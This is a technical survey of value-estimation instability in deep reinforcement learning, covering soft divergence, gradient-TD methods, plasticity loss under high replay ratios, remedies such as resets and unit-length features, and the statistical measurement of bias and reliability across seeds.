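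"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tracked the largest absolute action value in every run. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. The paper called any estimate beyond 100 soft divergence. This threshold catches only impossible values, so an estimate of 90 for a true return of 5 would not count.

No run diverged without bound, meaning that no value became too large for the computer to represent. But soft divergence was common, with estimates often climbing past a million early in training and then usually falling back below 100.

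The two-state example reproduces this rise and fall if it has a second learnable weight $u$, as in Van Hasselt and colleagues' version, where the values are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both states updated equally often, $w$ diverged in the original example. In this version, if $u$ starts at zero, $w$ grows at first, but the updates also push $u$ towards 3, where the values are $4w$ and $5w$ instead of $w$ and $2w$. The TD errors are then $+0.5w$ and $-0.5w$. The update of $s_2$ has the larger effect on $w$, because its gradient is 5 rather than 4, so $w$ shrinks. A deep network has far more weights with which to separate the two values, which may be why its estimates recover, though this example does not prove it.

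The four bootstrap targets differ in which network picks the next action and which estimates its value. Double Q-learning, covered in its own section below, uses different networks for these two steps to reduce overestimation.

| Bootstrap target | Picks the action | Values the action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | delayed copy | current network | 33% |
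| Target Q-learning | delayed copy | delayed copy | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current network | delayed copy | about 10% |

Using separate networks to choose and value actions, with the current network still valuing them, cut the rate of divergence from 61% to 33%. Keeping this split but valuing actions with the delayed copy cut it to about 10%. Target networks and reducing maximisation bias therefore both help in practice, although target networks cannot prevent divergence in the two-state example. Overestimation and the deadly triad have separate causes, but in these agents they made each other worse.

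Longer returns had the largest effect. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ actual rewards before it bootstraps, so it multiplies the estimate by $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs diverged softly at $n = 1$ and 21% at $n = 10$. In the two-state example, the target becomes $\gamma^n \cdot 2w$, which drops below $w$ at seven steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, but only at 69 steps with the study's discount of 0.99. Ten steps helped far more in Atari than the example predicts, perhaps because a deep network rarely ties one state's value to twice another's. A drawback of longer returns is that the rewards in the sum came from whatever older policy collected the data, and Murphy points out that the target is strictly valid only if the actions in between match the current policy.

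Van Hasselt and colleagues found that soft divergence in plain Q-learning rose from 53% of runs with small networks to 67% with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every network size. They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a more flexible function should behave more like a table.

Stronger prioritisation also increased soft divergence. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the current policy would produce. Going from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Importance-sampling weights, which give the oversampled transitions smaller updates, reduced this effect somewhat.

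Settings with impossible values tended to score worse, but the two were only loosely related. Some Q-learning settings had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the inflation left the ranking of actions mostly unchanged. Larger networks produced more impossible values and also the best scores. The best configuration even used the plain Q-learning target, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling. The study therefore supports treating soft divergence as a warning sign, but it cannot show how much the inflated values contributed to poor play. The runs also lasted only a tenth of the 200 million frames common in Atari research, so they cannot rule out divergence later in training.

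### Updates that follow a true gradient

Target networks and longer returns do not fix the underlying flaw, which is that the update ignores its own effect on the target. Baird proposed including that effect by using gradient descent on the squared TD error. In the two-state example, half the squared TD error is $0.32w^2$, and gradient descent on it shrinks $w$ by 6.4% per update, whereas the earlier update made $w$ grow by 8% on the same data.

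His method, the residual gradient, can make correct values worse when transitions are random. Suppose a state worth 0 leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1, with no reward. If all three values are correct, the average TD error is zero. But each individual TD error is $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, so the average squared error is $\gamma^2$, and gradient descent reduces it by pulling the correct values 1 and −1 towards zero. Avoiding this requires two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state. An agent acting in the world sees only one, though a simulator can supply both. The method also converges slowly, according to *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025).

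Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues developed in 2008 and 2009, avoid the need for a second sample. The Bellman error of a state is its expected TD error. Some of this error may remain whatever the weights are, so the methods project it onto the functions the approximator can represent and minimise the square of the result. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) identifies this projected Bellman error as the objective that all Gradient-TD methods share.

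To compute the gradient, the agent trains a second estimator $h(s)$ to predict the expected TD error. The variant called TDC, for TD with gradient correction, then updates the value function by

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\delta\,\nabla v(s) - \gamma\,h(s)\,\nabla v(s')\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error. The first term is the ordinary TD update, and the correction accounts for the effect on the target. In the two-state example the gradients are 1 and 2. Once $h$ has learned the TD error of $0.8w$, the bracket equals $0.8w - 0.9 \times 0.8w \times 2 = -0.64w$, so $w$ again shrinks by 6.4% per update. For linear functions, these methods converge even off-policy, and they reach the same solution as ordinary TD where TD converges.

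Deep reinforcement learning nevertheless made little use of these methods. Patterson and colleagues note that they need a second set of learned weights, that their importance-sampling corrections add variance, and that practitioners complained of poor performance. The main obstacle they cite is that the projection was defined only for linear functions. A nonlinear version from 2009 required second derivatives of the network, and few people adopted it. Patterson and colleagues worried about adding to the "theoretically sound but practically ignored methods".

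Their own solution was to redefine the objective as

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_s d(s)\,\big(2\,\bar\delta(s)\,h(s) - h(s)^2\big),$$

where $\bar\delta(s)$ is the Bellman error and $d(s)$ the weight on each state. For any one state the bracket is largest when $h(s) = \bar\delta(s)$, and it then equals the squared Bellman error. Restricting $h$ to a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as the functions that a second neural network can express, takes the place of the linear projection and removes the need for second derivatives.

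### Gradient-TD methods in 2025 and 2026

Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, extended this objective to returns that average over many lengths, and built two deep agents on it. One of them, Gradient PPO, replaces the critic update in PPO. On four simulated robots, with 30 seeds each, it clearly beat PPO on two and matched it on the others, without running more slowly. But Gradient PPO was tuned on these same tasks while PPO used its usual default settings, which favours the new method.

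Their other agent, QRC(λ), learns from each step as it happens and keeps no replay buffer. It beat an ordinary version of the same algorithm, Q(λ), in all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. This comparison is fairer because they tuned both agents in the same way. In both experiments, a variant called TDRC gave the best results. It adds a penalty that keeps $h$ small, which brings the method closer to ordinary TD.

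A follow-up, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), weakens the case for the gradient correction. It introduced an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, based on how strongly that weight affects the network's output. With this optimiser, the ordinary actor-critic matched or beat the gradient-TD version on all seven simulated robot tasks, and Q(λ) and QRC(λ) performed about equally on MinAtar. Elelimy and White suggest that the optimiser helped close the earlier gap. If so, part of the advantage reported in 2025 came from compensating for poorly scaled steps.

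The theory for neural networks is also incomplete. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that gradient-TD methods converge off-policy with nonlinear functions, but that there is no known proof that they reach the best solution. Elelimy and colleagues report that nobody had proved convergence for TDC in the nonlinear case, although the best-performing agents build on TDC. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) has since offered a convergence analysis for two-layer networks.

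These experiments do little to test whether gradient-TD methods remain stable when learning from off-policy data, which is what they were designed to do. PPO learns from data its current policy has just collected, and the agents without a replay buffer learn only from their latest step, so the data stay close to on-policy. Training on a large store of another policy's data would be a harder test, but neither the 2025 paper nor its follow-up includes one.

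## How heavy reuse of data damages the value network

An agent with a replay buffer can train on the same transition many times. The update-to-data ratio, also called the replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates the agent makes per step in the environment. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and actor-critic agents usually make one per step. *R2R2* (2026) describes a recent trend towards ratios of about 20. High ratios are attractive because an extra update takes only computing time, while a step in the environment may require moving a real robot.

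Beyond some ratio, however, agents often learn less from the same amount of data, and some stop learning altogether. Most experiments on this failure use soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DDPG. SAC's actor samples actions from a learned distribution and receives a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which counteracts overestimation.

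### Primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the damage from heavy data reuse to primacy bias, "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". A replay buffer makes this more likely because early transitions are available for longer. If an agent keeps all its data and draws 256 transitions at random for one update per step, then after $T$ steps it has drawn the $i$-th transition about $256 \ln(T/i)$ times. After a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for the 1,000th transition and 180 times for the 500,000th. At 32 updates per step, these counts rise to about 57,000 and 5,700.

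To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues collected 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot and trained SAC on them for 100,000 updates before resuming normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

In a second, more informative experiment on the same task, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. When they gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised agent, that agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, and the fault lay in its networks. The experiment does not show that the networks overfitted, since so many updates could have damaged them in other ways.

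### Falling rank of the learned features

The last hidden layer of a value network outputs a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer computes each value as a weighted sum of them. If the features of different states become too similar, the final layer can no longer give those states independent values. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the effective rank,

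$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ holds the $d$ features of many state-action pairs, and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are its singular values in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how strongly the features vary in one independent direction. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the total. In DQN agents trained on fixed Atari datasets, the effective rank often ended between 20 and 100, although the networks had 512 features. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner and led to lower scores.

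Kumar and colleagues traced the fall in effective rank to bootstrapping. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on actual returns. In a simplified model of the network, repeated bootstrapping makes the value function a sum over many rounds. A component with factor $\lambda$ contributes $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ to this sum. After one round, components with factors 0.9 and 0.5 both contribute 1, but after many rounds their contributions approach 10 and 2. The strongest components then dominate, which lowers the effective rank.

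The evidence that low rank causes poor performance is weaker. In a small grid world where Kumar and colleagues could compute $Q^*$ exactly, the features became steadily worse at representing it as the rank fell. A penalty on the singular values also improved scores on fixed Atari datasets, though it may have helped for reasons other than rank. The rank collapsed even when they reinitialised the network before every round of fitting, so the collapse need not come from damage that builds up in the weights, and reinitialising them will not necessarily fix it.

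### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual neurons. They divided each neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer,

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for input $x$ and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. Most of their analysis used a threshold of zero, so that only completely silent neurons counted. The share of dormant neurons rose throughout DQN training, and neurons that fell silent mostly stayed silent.

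Moving targets seem to contribute more to neuron dormancy than changing data does, and Sokar and colleagues have good evidence for this. When they trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but when they shuffled the labels from time to time, the number jumped at every shuffle. In reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, dormancy still rose with ordinary bootstrapped targets but fell with fixed random ones.

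The effect of dormancy on performance is harder to establish. Removing dormant neurons during training did not change the agent's scores, so any harm must come from the loss of capacity for later learning. To test this, Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN with many dormant neurons to copy the outputs of a better agent. The DQN got worse during training, while a newly initialised network kept improving. But the two networks also differed in their weights and features, so dormancy may not have been the reason. Higher replay ratios came with both more dormancy and lower scores, but Sokar and colleagues do not treat this correlation as conclusive.

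### Growing weights and loss of plasticity

Falling rank and dormant neurons are both possible signs that a network is losing plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. *AltNet* (2025) counts plasticity as lost when further training improves a network less than it would improve a freshly initialised one.

Clare Lyle and colleagues measured plasticity by how well a network could fit new random labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, they identified inactive neurons, growing weights and falling rank as separate mechanisms that do not always occur together. The survey also reports that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on a series of tasks and found that they lost all plasticity within a few million updates. An agent's data usually change less abruptly than that, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing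 World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss was a smaller problem when the change was gradual.

Growing weights can slow learning directly in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that multiplying the weights before such a layer by $c$ leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by $c$. If the weights double, the gradient halves, and each step is also smaller relative to the weights.

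Weight growth works less well as a general explanation for loss of plasticity. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), a deep linear network kept its plasticity even though its weights grew steadily. Small weights are not a reliable sign of health either, because a network's weights can shrink when more of its neurons stop working. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that dormant neurons receive no gradient, so nothing counteracts the shrinking of their weights by weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

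*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes another cause, a collapse in the Hessian. This matrix describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Researchers have not agreed on which of these causes matters most, and *AltNet* describes the precise cause as unknown.

### Resets, shrinking and recycling

The simplest remedy starts the network again. Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC as follows.

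1. Every 200,000 steps, they replace all weights of the actor and both critics with new random ones.
2. They reinitialise the target networks and clear the optimiser's running averages.
3. They keep the replay buffer and return to normal training.

Agents that learn from images have only their last layers reset, because the earlier layers hold visual features that take longer to relearn. On the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds per task, resets raised SAC's interquartile mean from 501 to 656 and that of DrQ, an image-based agent, from 569 to 762. On Atari-100k, with 20 seeds per game, resets raised the SPR agent's score from 0.380 to 0.478. Each comparison uses the best settings found with and without resets. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

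Each reset causes a temporary collapse in performance, which would be a serious problem for a robot at work. The agent also needs its old data to recover, and emptying the buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. Sokar and colleagues add that storing all past data becomes difficult in longer training and that recovery takes many updates. Despite these drawbacks, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to train with about ten times more updates per environment step than usual. At higher replay ratios, a network loses its ability to learn after fewer environment steps, so they reset more often as the ratio rose.

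Shrink-and-perturb is a partial reset. In a common form, it replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta_{\text{new}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are fresh random weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives a full reset, and $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing. The agent keeps some of what it has learned, but someone has to choose both $\lambda$ and the interval, and the method still disturbs its current values. In a network with three layers, ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs) and no constant terms, shrinking every weight by a factor of 0.8 multiplies the output by $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, before the new weights have any effect.

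Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, changes only the dormant neurons. At regular intervals it does the following.

1. It computes every neuron's score on a batch of data.
2. It gives each neuron below the threshold new random incoming weights.
3. It sets that neuron's outgoing weights to zero.

The new incoming weights make the neuron active again, while the zero outgoing weights stop it from immediately adding noise to the output. If the neuron was completely silent, the network's output does not change, so there is no collapse to recover from. The output does change slightly with the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in their main experiments. ReDo also requires tuning this threshold, and it does not remove all dormancy.

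Sokar and colleagues tested DQN on 17 Atari games with five seeds and replay ratios from 0.25 to 2. Ordinary DQN's performance collapsed at the higher ratios, but it improved when they added ReDo, which recycles dormant neurons. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also beat periodic resets and weight decay, which did about equally well, though the comparison is not quite fair to resets because they work best at higher ratios. As a control, the researchers recycled randomly chosen neurons or the most active ones, and performance collapsed. The choice of neurons therefore matters, which supports dormancy as part of the cause.

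### Exploding values as a rival explanation

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with excessive early training in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* and examined the critic's values. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then trained SAC for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data. The values were reasonable at first and then exploded. Longer training on these transitions led to larger values and lower returns afterwards.

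Many of these agents eventually recovered, but they first had to unlearn the enormous values, which took a long time and many new transitions. Nikishin and colleagues had used a harder task and a tenth as much data, which may be why their agent did not recover.

The values exploded even for states and actions in the training data. An overfitted critic should be accurate on that data and wrong elsewhere, so Hussing and colleagues argue that the critic had failed to fit its data. They saw the same thing in ordinary training on a simulated humanoid task with 32 updates per step. The critic's training loss became very large, and the values exploded at different times in different seeds, not only near the start.

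One proposed explanation is that the explosion in value estimates begins with actions missing from the replay buffer. If the critic overrates the action that the actor would now take in a transition's next state, the target rises, and the buffer holds no data to correct the error. Adam, the standard optimiser, then speeds up the growth. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set the size and direction of each step.

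To test the role of unseen actions, Hussing and colleagues added a penalty that kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer. The penalty made the explosion much smaller but did not prevent it. They also replaced Adam during early training. With gradient descent and ordinary momentum, which uses only the average gradient, the explosion almost disappeared. With RMSProp, which uses only the average squared gradient, it was even larger than with Adam. These results suggest that the squared-gradient term is a cause, but they call the evidence preliminary. Ordinary gradient descent also learns more slowly, which may explain part of the difference. With ReLU activations, it made the actor diverge.

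Some researchers still attribute the damage to overfitting. Li et al. (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, improved agents by choosing the regularisation that gave the lowest TD error on held-out data. But exploding values would also produce large errors on held-out data, so this result does not show whether overfitting or exploding values caused the damage.

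### Unit-length features compared with resets

Hussing and colleagues' own remedy divides the critic's feature vector $\phi$ by its length before the final layer:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|}.$$

When the features are scaled to unit length, no value can exceed the length of the final layer's weight vector $w$, however large the earlier weights become. The critic can still learn large values where the rewards justify them, but only by making $w$ longer. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, only partly reduced the explosion in values after excessive early training. Unit-length features prevented it, and the agent began to learn as soon as new data arrived.

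The main comparison used SAC on 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with ten seeds each. At both 8 and 32 updates per step, SAC with unit-length features clearly outperformed ordinary SAC without resets. With 8 updates per step, it matched the mean and interquartile mean of ordinary SAC with resets at 32, so it needed only a quarter as many updates. This is the strongest evidence that exploding values cause much of the failure, because the agent's weights were never reset.

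With unit-length features alone, performance still fell slightly when the ratio rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the loss, and resetting both actor and critic gave the best mean and interquartile mean of any method compared. Something other than exploding critic values must therefore limit learning at high ratios, and part of the problem lies in the actor. On one hopping task, the problem seemed to be excessive pessimism, because using a single critic instead of the lower of two critics' estimates worked better than full resets.

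Resets and unit-length features differed most in performance on tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints to control. Ordinary SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while SAC with unit-length features performed well even at one update per step. A reset helps only if the buffer contains useful experience to relearn from, and the agent with resets never progressed far enough to collect any.

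This comparison also shows why the success of resets is weak evidence for any one cause. A reset removes inflated values, dormant neurons and large weights all at once. Nikishin and colleagues had seen resets rescue an agent whose values had diverged. ReDo is more selective. Recycling a silent neuron leaves every value unchanged, so ReDo's benefit on Atari cannot come from directly erasing inflated values.

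### Testing the explanations against one another

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tried to separate these explanations with 612 training runs on five simulated robots. They used very wide critics, with 2,048 neurons per layer and no normalisation, so that failures would be common. A run counted as failed when the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$ or the average absolute value of its output exceeded $10^6$.

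With 16 updates per step on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's neurons became dormant and its rank fell sharply. But its value estimates stayed in the hundreds, no run failed, and returns kept rising up to 60,000 steps, so dormancy and low rank are not enough to stop learning.

On two other robots, at four updates per step, only some seeds failed within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues checked which measurements at 15,000 steps predicted the failures. For each measurement, the table gives the probability that a failing run ranks above a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5.

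| Measurement at 15,000 steps | Walker2d (31 of 64 failed) | Ant (11 of 32 failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the critic's values | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank since learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.381 | 0.372 |

Dormancy did not help predict failure. The fall in rank predicted it about as well as growing values did, because the two began at nearly the same time. The test therefore counts against dormancy, but it cannot show whether falling rank contributes to the explosion or only accompanies it. The test is also biased towards exploding values, because it counted a run as failed only if its values or loss exploded.

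Dormancy and low rank may slow learning without stopping it. On HalfCheetah, periodic critic resets gave higher returns at 60,000 steps in all six pairs of runs with matching seeds, although no value estimates had exploded. One run that Bu and colleagues continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best return. Its value estimates were above 1,000, but it did not meet their definition of failure.

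Preventing the explosion did not guarantee better learning either. Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden layer's outputs, to the critic on Walker2d. None of the 32 runs with normalisation failed, while 17 of the 32 without it did. But in the 15 pairs where neither version failed, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Layer normalisation also reduced dormancy and rank loss, so this experiment does not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of preventing the explosion.

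The width of the critics limits how far these results apply. With the more usual 256 neurons per layer and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs failed within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. Hussing and colleagues did see values explode in networks of that width, but at 32 updates per step and on a harder task.

Results from other settings also suggest being cautious about judging an agent by its feature rank or share of dormant neurons. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of simulated drones, two versions of a method had almost the same share of dormant neurons, but one had an abrupt drop in return. The baseline kept a higher feature rank than the main version of the method, without a correspondingly better policy.

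## How value errors, stability and the benefit of a fix are measured

Feature rank and dormant neurons describe the inside of a value network, but they do not show whether its value estimates are accurate. To check accuracy, researchers let the agent act and compare each estimate with the return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards the agent then collects. If the network values a move at 12 and the discounted rewards that follow add up to 9, the estimate was 3 too high. A single return may be unusually high or low, so researchers have to average over many, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate.

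### Comparing estimates with sampled returns

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured overestimation in Atari agents as follows.

1. After every 250,000 steps of training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps. It acts greedily except for about one random action in a thousand.
2. They discard any episode that is still running when this phase ends.
3. For each state and action in the remaining episodes, they record the network's estimate and the discounted sum of the rewards that followed.
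4. They subtract the average return from the average estimate.

With $N$ recorded pairs, the result is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q(s_i,a_i) - G_i\big),$$

where $G_i$ is the return that followed the $i$-th pair.

The test has to use the policy whose return the values estimate. Q-learning estimates the return of greedy play, so if the agent took random actions 10% of the time during the test, its returns would usually be lower and accurate values would look inflated. But a completely greedy agent can get stuck. In *Breakout*, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing a life, and an agent whose greedy action is something else would wait forever unless it occasionally took a random action.

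The measured returns must also use the same rewards as the value estimates. Atari agents usually train on clipped rewards, so comparing their estimates with the raw game score would suggest huge underestimation. SAC's critics predict returns that include a bonus for varied actions, so the measured returns must include it too.

If a time limit cuts off a test episode that could have continued, the later rewards are missing, and counting them as zero makes the value estimates look too high. Nagarajan and colleagues stop an episode after 27,000 steps and add the network's own estimate for the last state. This puts some of the network's error into the return used to measure that error, but the effect is tiny because discounting gives the added estimate a weight below 0.005 for over 98% of the pairs in such an episode. In 37 of the 57 games, no test episode reached the limit.

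In *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*, Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues (2021) needed to estimate returns repeatedly during training without running extra episodes. They took recent episodes from a small replay buffer, summed $k$ rewards from each starting state, and added the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. They excluded states with fewer than $k$ steps left before the time limit. The results closely matched estimates from fresh episodes of the current policy.

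The choice of $k$ matters because the critic's estimate appears on both sides of the comparison. If every estimate is too high by $b$, the measured bias is only $b(1-\gamma^k)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 63% of the true bias for $k = 100$ and over 99% for $k = 500$. But in an episode that stops at 1,000 steps, only about half the states are followed by at least 500 rewards.

### Errors that cancel in the average

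Suppose the value estimates are 20 too high in half of the visited states and 20 too low in the other half. The average error is zero, although every estimate is wrong by 20. These errors could lead the agent to choose worse actions than a uniform error of +20 would. Averaging over seeds can hide errors in the same way.

Averaging the absolute errors would prevent this cancellation, but it also counts ordinary randomness as error. If an action gives a return of +1 or −1 with equal chance, its correct value is 0, yet every observed return differs from it by 1. To separate error from randomness, a researcher can return the simulator to the same state many times, average the returns, and then compare the average with the estimate. This takes many simulator runs and is usually impossible with a real robot. The researcher also has to force the agent to try actions it would not choose, because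 otherwise the test would not measure their values.

Bringing the average error close to zero does not always improve behaviour. Kuznetsov and colleagues built agents that adjust their pessimism according to the measured bias, as described in a later section. On the walking robot Walker2d and the game *Pixelcopter*, these agents had a bias closer to zero than agents with some fixed settings, but their returns were worse. The researchers suggest that applying the same correction in every state was too crude. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise found that less overestimation did not necessarily mean higher scores. Measuring bias can confirm that a fix lowers inflated values, but returns are needed to judge whether the fix is useful.

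### How much results vary between seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an agent on HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Only the random seed changed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

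This p-value is only a rough guide. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows one of them. The test also covered the whole learning curves, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. The experiment shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes similar differences between five-run averages for DDPG, and notes that several well-known codebases include a routine for finding the best seed. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

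A power calculation estimates how many seeds a comparison needs. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the true difference between two algorithms. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, does this calculation for a standard deviation of 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99. The numbers depend on the task, but halving the difference always quadruples the number of seeds. The formula also assumes roughly normal averages, which is doubtful when a few runs fail completely.

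Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that using the same fixed seeds for every paper would not show how an algorithm performs with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds might favour some algorithms. A fixed seed also may not make a run repeatable, because some calculations on graphics processors vary from run to run.

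### Reliability during and after training

The spread between final scores is only one kind of instability. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for training runs and finished policies. For typical spread they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For bad outcomes they use the conditional value at risk,

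$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le q_\alpha],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes fall. It is the average of the worst outcomes.

| Source of variation | Typical spread | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between tests | Average of the worst drops between tests, and of the worst falls from an earlier peak |
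| Different training runs | Interquartile range of their scores | Average final score of the worst runs |
| Different episodes of one finished policy | Interquartile range of their returns | Average return of the worst episodes |

The two measures of drops within a run can give different results. If an agent scores 60, 50, 40 and 30 in successive tests, it never loses more than 10 from one test to the next, but it ends 30 below its peak.

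Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3, a variant of DDPG with two critics, had similar median performance, clearly better than the other three. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both did relatively badly on the measures for finished policies. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN, had a higher median than IQN, an agent that predicts a distribution of returns, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so the worst runs of any one game are just one or two runs, and the result depends on combining ranks over many games. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on these measures to compare reward functions for agents that defend computer networks.

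Variation between episodes played by one agent is easy to confuse with variation between agents trained from different seeds. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studies how much a single trained Atari agent's score varies across episodes. Playing 100 episodes with each of eight agents produces 800 scores, but only eight independent training results. An interval calculated from the 800 scores would describe those eight agents precisely but could be badly wrong about another agent trained the same way.

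### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Most papers combine scores from many tasks into one number. Suppose eight runs score 2, 10, 48, 50, 52, 54, 60 and 300. Their mean is 72, although only one run scored above 60. If that run had scored 60 instead of 300, the mean would be 42. The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 51 in both cases.

The interquartile mean (IQM), which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here it is $(48+50+52+54)/4 = 51$. One extreme run can dominate the mean but not the IQM, and the IQM uses more of the data than the median does. When they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari-100k games, the IQM varied much less than the median between sets of runs. The median's uncertainty became small only with 50 to 100 runs. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm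 could have medians that differed by 20%.

But the IQM is a poor measure of rare failures, which stability fixes are often meant to prevent. Suppose a fix raises the two failed runs, with scores of 2 and 10, to 50 and changes nothing else.

| Summary | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72 | 83 |
| Median | 51 | 51 |
| IQM | 51 | 51.5 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 6 | 49 |

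The fix removes every failure but barely changes the IQM. In a benchmark with 26 games and five runs of each, the lowest quarter contains about 32 of the 130 scores, so an agent could fail in every run of six games without the size of those failures affecting its IQM. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 50, the fix reduces the gap from 11.25 to 0.25.

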